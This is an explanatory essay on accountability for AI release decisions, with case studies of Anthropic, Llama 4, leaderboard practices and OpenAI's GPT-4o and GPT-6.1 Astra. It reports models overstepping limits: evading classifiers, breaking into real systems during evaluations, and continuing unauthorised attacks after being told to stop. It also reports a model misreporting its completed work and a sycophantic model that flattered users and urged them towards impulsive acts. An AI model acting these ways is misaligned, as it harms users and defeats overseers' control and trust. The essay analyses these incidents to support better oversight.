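# Accountability for AI model releases when one developer controls training, testing and distribution

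## Release decisions and what accountability for them requires

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make an AI model available, to whom, in what form and with which safeguards. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training the program on data. The companies that build the most capable models usually collect the training data, train the model, run most of the safety tests, decide on the release, sell access and watch for abuse themselves. As a result, the developer holds most of the evidence about whether a release was wise, and regulators, customers and the public have little to judge it by except what the company publishes.

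Developers rarely if ever share how they make release decisions, according to Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Release*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that justifying a release means documenting and validating the reasoning that leads from the test results to the decision. It adds that some regulatory frameworks, including one from the European Commission, now require companies to give this reasoning in a report on the model.

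### One model from training to use

Claude Opus 5, which the American company Anthropic released in July 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic documents its releases at length. It does so mainly in a system card, an account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards published with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It names two cleaning methods, deduplication and classification. Anthropic keeps the data, but website operators have limited independent evidence because they can tell when its crawler has visited their pages.

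Training produces snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in the process, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need the helpful-only version because it shows what the model could do for someone who got past its protections. For example, Anthropic used it to test whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, and judged that the model fell well short. The company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outside testers ran some and shared their results with Anthropic. They included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model's hacking ability.

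To decide whether to release a model, Anthropic compares test results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, rules on catastrophic risk that the company wrote for itself. One threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel chemical and biological weapons. On the automated tests for this, Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted Anthropic model, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not meet the threshold, relying partly on other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger of the two in this field. That conclusion may well be right, but it required judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the threshold had also changed, from covering AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to covering AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.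 It also reported that Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help such actors while staying under the new threshold.

Anthropic sets out more of its reasoning in risk reports, which cover all its models and appear every few months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, these reports include the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. If those reasons rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees the company set up to oversee its public mission.

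Anthropic redacts its risk reports before publishing them. In a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it said it removes passages that would help people misuse the model or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. In the contents list of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted". METR, an outside assessor that measures what AI systems can do, saw more when it reviewed one section of that report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the additional material as five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic wrote the answers to the questions METR chose, which limits auditability, the extent to which an outsider can check a developer's claims against evidence the developer did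 not select.

Once people are using the model, the evidence consists mainly of logs. Anthropic screens requests with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or outputs they classify as harmful, and it controls who gets an exemption. It also monitored internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get round classifiers or network restrictions, and a few to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Nobody without the logs can recompute that figure. Such assessments can also become outdated quickly. In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote of "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

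### Forms of release

A developer can also keep a model to itself and still use it. SiliconANGLE reported in August, in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), that Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report that it had built a model more capable than Mythos 5. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them. Some of this could go into public system cards and some into private reports to regulators.

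For models that are released, the usual contrast between "open" and "closed" is too coarse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, drawing on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen examples | Keep all study of the model in-house |
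| Gradual or staged | Partial access that widens over a set period | Study misuse between stages |
| Hosted | Use through an interface to the developer's servers | Watch use and revoke access |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface, sometimes with tools to adapt the model | Track users and limit how much they can do |
| Downloadable | The weights, usually without the training data | Little, since users can run copies unobserved and disable safety controls |
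| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Little, as with downloadable models |

Gating limits access to users whom the developer or a government has approved, and a developer can combine it with hosting or with downloads. It works much better with hosting, where the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules. An approved user who has downloaded the weights can pass them on. This can happen quickly. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later. OpenAI had more success with staging in 2019, when it released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms in the meantime.

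Solaiman argues that as systems become more open, outsiders can audit them more easily, but developers find their risks harder to control. She worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, so she is not neutral in the debate over openness, though in her framework she describes drawbacks to both open and closed release.

In the 2025 paper, Solaiman and colleagues separate what a developer makes available from what people can actually use, and break access down into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but running it locally took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. An academic auditor may be unable to afford that. A simple chat interface, by contrast, puts a closed model within reach of millions of people, some of them malicious. Hosted models also make accountability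 harder because the provider can change them without notice, so an outsider who tested a model last month may have tested a version that users no longer get.

### Explaining a decision and answering for it

A company can document a release thoroughly without anyone being able to hold it to account. The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government, in particular *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

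Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely giving out information. For him, consequences can include fines, a veto or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can prompt a parliament to put pressure on a minister.

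A system card alone does not meet this test, because it informs the general public, whereas Bovens requires an account to a specific forum that can question it. A letter from US congressman Greg Casar comes closer. He wrote to ask about Anthropic's finding that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, such as which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered. A letter from one member of Congress carries no formal penalty, so its effect depends on publicity and on whether others in government act.

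Bovens was writing about public bodies, and his scheme does not automatically apply to private companies. A minister owes parliament an account because of the office. A company's obligation must come from another source, and Bovens's scheme allows for a law, a contract or a voluntary commitment. Anthropic's arrangements with its Trust are voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The Next Web later reported that the Trust had not requested one. That does not disqualify the arrangement in Bovens's terms, since he requires only that consequences be possible, but a power to request a review is much weaker than a power to punish or stop anything.

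A forum must also decide whom to hold to account. This can be difficult because so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, which is easy and common in law, or make the person at the top answer for everyone. It can also try to judge individuals by what each of them did, which is fairer but requires internal records that the forum may not have.

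### Authority to stop a release

Accountability in this sense mostly applies after the fact. It can make people more careful beforehand, but a forum that only learns of a release afterwards cannot prevent it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while this can still change the outcome, with accountability for failing to do so. In the paper's view, technical means are not enough, because a shutdown mechanism offers little protection unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

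They propose that every developer should say publicly who can stop a decision. To make the answer checkable, the developer must identify a decision owner, meaning a person with defined authority, because nobody can ask a committee or a job title to explain an approval afterwards. The developer must also give the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect, and a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result. Finally, the developer must point to a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. They are stricter than Bovens on this last point, since they regard an unused and untested stop authority as a claim and not a fact.

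Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a record of decisions provides only answerability. Answerability becomes accountability if the explanation in the record can lead to correction, institutional change or a sanction. The record should also cover earlier decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, because the release decision is the last of potentially hundreds.

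The proposal is untested, and the paper acknowledges that theory cannot establish whether the measures would work. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Naming individuals can also backfire, because people with too much personal exposure may choose whichever option is easiest to defend, much as a surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients. The paper proposes judging people on how they decided rather than on how things turned out, but concedes that this only narrows the problem. Still, it seems right that at most developers, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators with employee-level access, but under the plans the paper examines, those evaluators could not stop a release either.

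### Single control, for and against

The most obvious objection to single control is a conflict of interest, because the developer designs the tests, judges the results and profits if the model passes. Even a team acting in good faith may, after months of work on a model, read an ambiguous result in its favour or find good reasons to redefine a threshold that the model is about to cross. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people.

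When one firm trains a model and another sells access to it, the seller may demand test results or audit rights before signing, because its own reputation and liability are at stake. The seller's files then contain evidence that the developer does not control. A developer that distributes its own model never has to satisfy such a partner. How much this matters is uncertain, since commercial contracts are often confidential and both firms may want a quick launch. A separate firm can also fail as a check. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was formally independent, but Enron paid it millions and it approved Enron's accounts.

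*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) raises a different worry, that the provider knows the model best but is not fully exposed to the settings in which others use it. A hospital or a school may face consequences that the developer never tested for. Solaiman similarly doubts that one organisation will often have the range of expertise needed to foresee a system's effects, and warns that closed development concentrates power in a few wealthy firms.

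One argument for letting the developer control release is that it understands its training process and evaluation methods better than its customers do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* concedes that this control may prevent irresponsible releases that users could not detect in time. Another argument is that responsibility stays with one organisation. With open weights, where model parameters are published for anyone to download, one organisation may train a model, another host it, a third adapt it and a fourth build it into a product. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, firmly supports open weights but accepts that this division makes it harder to say who is responsible for harm. He would give each organisation duties according to what it controls.

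Speed is probably the best practical argument for a developer keeping control of distribution. A company that hosts its own model can block a user, tighten a filter, restore an earlier version or withdraw the model without negotiating with anyone, but it cannot do this for weights it has already published.

These advantages are real, but they do not answer the objections. Undivided responsibility tells a court or regulator whom to approach, without giving it any evidence or any power over the company. The ability to withdraw a model quickly protects people only if the developer notices the problem and is willing to act, or if someone else can make it act. So the merits of single control depend heavily on what surrounds it, and that differs from one release to another. Four questions help to establish it in a given case:

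- **Who held the evidence?** It matters whether anyone outside the company saw test results, logs or internal warnings, and who selected what they saw.
- **Who decided?** A useful answer identifies a person or body with the authority to say no, and the reasons they had at the time.
- **Who screened use?** The developer, a cloud platform, an app store or a model repository may check users, requests or uploaded models for signs of misuse, or each may leave it to the others.
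- **Who could stop or reverse the decision?** This includes anyone outside the company with the power to do so, and whether they could use it before the harm was done.

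## Llama 4 and the gap between the tested and the released model

On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a popular public leaderboard also called Chatbot Arena. That score put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that was different from the one people could download. A week later the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

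LMArena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calls these contests battles and converts the results into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Only the differences between scores matter. Ties aside, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

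Voters may reward presentation as well as substance. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The experimental version came fifth in LMArena's "style control" ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting. That is still far above 32nd, so length and formatting probably do not explain the whole gap.

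The released model was stronger than its leaderboard rank suggests. The Decoder pointed out that many models on the leaderboard were only a few points apart, and that some older systems ranked above widely used Anthropic models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. Its page *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 tracked at the time of release, which is a respectable result but less useful for publicity than second place.

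### What Meta and LMArena said

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions, that the one tested on LMArena was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The article also noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. This is the best case for Meta, but Meta did not tell readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary on the release, called the results "fake" and objected that Meta had not released the model behind its main claim.

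Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality that users reported on early problems with the software that services used to run the models. This could explain some complaints, but not a leaderboard entry that came from a different model. An anonymous post, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, made the more serious claim that Meta's leadership had suggested mixing test questions into the later stages of training. Al-Dahle said that this was untrue and that Meta would never do it. Nobody has publicly verified the anonymous claim.

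LMArena blamed Meta in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also promised to change its policies and to test the downloadable version, which it could do without Meta's help because the weights were public.

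In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further and told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* also quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks, or standardised tests, to get better results. This suggests that the problem went beyond LMArena, though he does not name the other tests in the quoted remarks. LeCun was probably not a direct witness, because he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. He was also leaving to start a company built on a rival approach.

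LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In Bovens's terms, people faced consequences, but from their own employer. If LeCun is right, Zuckerberg also punished the whole organisation for decisions that some of its members may have had no part in. LMArena could embarrass Meta and change its own rules, but it had no authority over Meta's advertising.

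### Twenty-seven private variants

In the month Llama 4 was released, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's own practices had made this sort of thing easier. They combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing under false names, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' responses about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that process images, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

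Private testing has legitimate uses. Near the end of development, a company often has several candidate models with different strengths, and votes from real users can help it choose one. But the best score is partly luck, so publishing it without disclosing the others is misleading.

Suppose that a developer enters 27 equally good variants. Each measured score includes a random error, because the prompts, voters and opponents differ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, statisticians can calculate how far the highest score will be above the true score on average, in units of the standard error (the typical size of a random error).

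| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If the published score is the highest score from 27 equally good variants, it is on average 2 standard errors too high. Most of that excess comes from the first ten variants.

The size of this effect depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points and the excess to about 13. An excess of that size can change the order of models with similar scores, but it would not put a mediocre model at the top.

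Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The second gap is harder to attribute to chance alone.

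LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, responded in a rebuttal that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the scores do not indicate any real difference. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places through luck.

Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these numbers depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 or so from the simple calculation above. The simulation also lets the variants differ in quality, so part of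 the gain comes from finding a better model, which benefits users if the developer releases it.

Arena also argued that the error shrinks as new votes arrive. This is true, because the new votes played no part in choosing which variant to release. Once a model has collected as many new votes as it had during testing, the average inflation in its score should halve. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 further votes had come in. But most of the publicity comes at launch, before those votes exist. New votes for the experimental Maverick also could not have corrected a claim about the downloadable version.

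Luck probably explains only a small part of Maverick's fall to 32nd, because LMArena described the experimental version as a customised model. The private tests may have mattered more as practice, since Meta could use each variant to learn more about what voters like.

LMArena also said in its defence that it published scores only for publicly released models, and that this kept developers from simply reporting their highest score. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of models, release the one that scored best and not mention the rest. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 case, where LMArena had published a score for a version whose weights Meta did not release.

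The two sides also disagree about favouritism. Singh and colleagues say that only a few preferred developers knew they could test many variants. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many models as LMArena had capacity to test. Neither side is neutral, since many of the researchers work at Cohere, which they acknowledge competes with Meta and Google, and LMArena was defending its own product. The researchers' proposed remedy does not depend on who is right. LMArena would publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three.

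### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Developers can also influence a test by paying for it. Epoch AI produces FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned these problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. Epoch could still test any company's models and publish the results, but it admitted that it had not been clear enough about OpenAI's role.

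Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote, in reply to a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch's contract had restricted what it could say and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders cannot audit a verbal agreement. The holdout set provides a partial check, because a model would raise suspicion if it did much better on the problems OpenAI has seen than on equally hard ones OpenAI has not seen.

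Keeping test problems secret helps prevent developers from training on them, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. It has made only 12 of the current 338 problems public, so most mathematicians had no chance to find the errors. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Even when an independent organisation owns and runs the test, the result can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must learn to play without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two main scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model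 carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

OpenAI had argued for such settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually its oldest moves too. With both settings changed, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI said it used the same settings in its products. This is a reasonable argument, since customers want to know how well the product works. ARC Prize kept the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. ARC Prize also acknowledged that it cannot see the reasoning the Provider Adapter preserves.

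ARC Prize labelled both scores and tested the same model each time, so this was not a repeat of Llama 4. But people sometimes left out the labels when they repeated the scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

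Smaller choices in testing can also affect a model's score. The testing company Artificial Analysis at first rejected some of Llama 4 Scout's answers because they began "The best answer is". When it started to accept them, Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43.

### What developers disclose about training data

A developer has even more control over training data than over tests. Meta wrote that it trained the Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, and their equivalents for images) from "diverse text, image, and video datasets", but it did not name the datasets in the launch post. It disclosed that it had dropped more than half of the examples from one later stage of training because other Llama models had rated them easy. Someone who downloads Maverick gets the model that resulted, but not the examples that Meta kept or dropped.

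Meta's limited disclosure is typical of AI developers. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 for what they disclose in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score in 2025 was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. Companies were least open about their training data and computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, which suggests that much more disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

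This secrecy makes it difficult to rule out contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. This can happen by accident because developers collect text from the web, where people post test questions. An outsider can write new questions of the same kind and check whether the model does worse on them. A worse result may mean that the model memorised the old questions, or that the new ones are harder. If the model does equally well, the developer may still have trained it on thousands of similar questions, in which case the score would be weak evidence of how well it does other kinds of work.

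Deliberate tuning is even harder to detect because it need not involve any test questions. On LMArena, for example, developers who serve their own models collect the prompts that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, it shows how a developer could raise a score considerably without copying any answers, and only the developer knows whether it has done so.

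### What outputs, internals and records can establish

Different kinds of access would help an auditor with different parts of the disputes above. Access to outputs lets an auditor send prompts to a model and read the answers. Access to internals also lets the auditor examine the weights and the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer. Access to records covers the training data, test logs, earlier versions and messages between staff.

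| Disputed point | Outputs | Internals | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the tested and released models are the same | Different behaviour can suggest that they are not | A comparison of both sets of weights settles it | Version logs show which one the developer submitted |
| How many variants the developer tested | A minimum, if outsiders can spot them | Nothing | The full number, if the logs are complete |
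| Whether the training data contained test questions | Hints, from a comparison with new questions | Stronger hints, from signs of memorised text | Copies, from a search of the data |
| Why the developer chose a version | Nothing | Nothing | Reasons that staff gave at the time |

The experimental and downloadable versions of Llama 4 behaved so differently that their outputs were enough to reveal the mismatch. A subtler substitution might have gone unnoticed. Singh and colleagues also used outputs to find 27 private variants, although they consider that count conservative.

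Anyone who downloaded Maverick had its weights, which supports Solaiman's view that outsiders can audit more open systems more easily. An auditor could, for example, measure whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of a test question. But a developer can train on paraphrases, which leave much fainter traces. So even with Maverick's weights, outsiders could not settle the anonymous accusation against Meta. They also never had the experimental version's weights for comparison.

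Records could answer most of the remaining questions. An auditor with the training data could search it for test questions and for large collections of similar ones. The summary of training data that EU law requires is too general for such a search. The auditor would also need some assurance that the archive contains the data the company used and that nobody had removed damaging material, so it matters whether outsiders can search the company's systems themselves or must rely on files the company selects. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might be able to search the systems themselves.

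A developer could easily publish a cryptographic hash of the weights it submits for testing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. People who download the model could then confirm that they have the version that was tested. Users of a hosted model never receive the file, so someone with access to the developer's servers would have to confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use.

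## The GPT-4o update that was reversed and the GPT-6.1 Astra release that was cancelled

Developers rarely publish their reasons for a release decision, but OpenAI did in May 2025, after a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version, released in late April, flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. In September 2026, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model had behaved deceptively in internal tests.

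Most of what outsiders know about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review that the company published on 2 May. It describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The potential for harm was considerable because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter April explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI later acknowledged that people had begun to rely on it for deeply personal advice.

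### Why the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, and OpenAI rates the answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

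Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while user feedback scores them 5 and 9. Training favours whichever answer has the higher weighted average score.

| Weight of user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.40 | 5.80 |
| 35% | 6.95 | 6.40 |
| 50% | 6.50 | 7.00 |

The flattering answer scores higher once user feedback counts for more than three-sevenths of the total, or about 43%. Two changes that each add 15 percentage points to that weight would look harmless if OpenAI tested them separately, but together they would reverse the result. Real training involves many more signals than this.

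OpenAI also had a chance to notice the problem when it evaluated the combined model before launch. Results from its offline evaluations, run on standard sets of test prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, even though some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for deception and for hallucination, where a model makes things up, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

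OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a test too, so the result was much weaker evidence than it appeared. Meta's chat version of Maverick did well with LMArena's voters, perhaps for a similar reason.

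The only warning came from expert testers, OpenAI staff who talk to each model at length before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few testers' impressions, even though its measurements were good. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule the testers because automated tests and user trials had gone well. That is fair in hindsight, but the testers' warning was vague, and a company that held back every update that seemed slightly off to someone would release very little. It seems harder to excuse that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though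 it had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

In its review, OpenAI is unusually candid about what went wrong, but it says only that "we" decided to launch and names nobody who approved the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want a decision owner who could explain why the users' ratings outweighed the testers' doubts.

### The reversal and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this so quickly because it hosts the model itself. Lawsuits over GPT-4o came later, and by OpenAI's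 account the decision to reverse the update was its own.

OpenAI promised several changes to its approval process:

- It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch.
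- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be minor.

Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI keeps the last promise by reading its release notes. The first promise is much more important but much harder to check, because the public normally sees nothing when testers' doubts stop a launch, and would see only an ordinary launch if managers overruled the testers again.

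### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

The new rule appears to have worked for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said on Monday 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal.

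In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had at first offered only to a limited group of customers. The newer model sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it also exceeded its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the second problem, which concerns "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for whether a model stays within what the user has allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing the job. Jain said the balance was difficult to get right. An agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) is of little use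 if it gives up at every obstacle, but some obstacles are deliberate limits. It is plausible that training the model to persist made it worse at respecting limits, though OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI would keep using Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour.

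Rai, Engadget and Digital Trends all drew on the Wall Street Journal's report, so their agreement does not corroborate it. They report that GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on honesty about completed work and on staying within instructions, but they do not name the tests or give scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed OpenAI's standard or fell far below it.

The best outside evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra comes from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute tested in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.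 The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The results make it more believable that OpenAI had trouble keeping these models within limits, but they do not show that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra.

### The successor and the missing comparison

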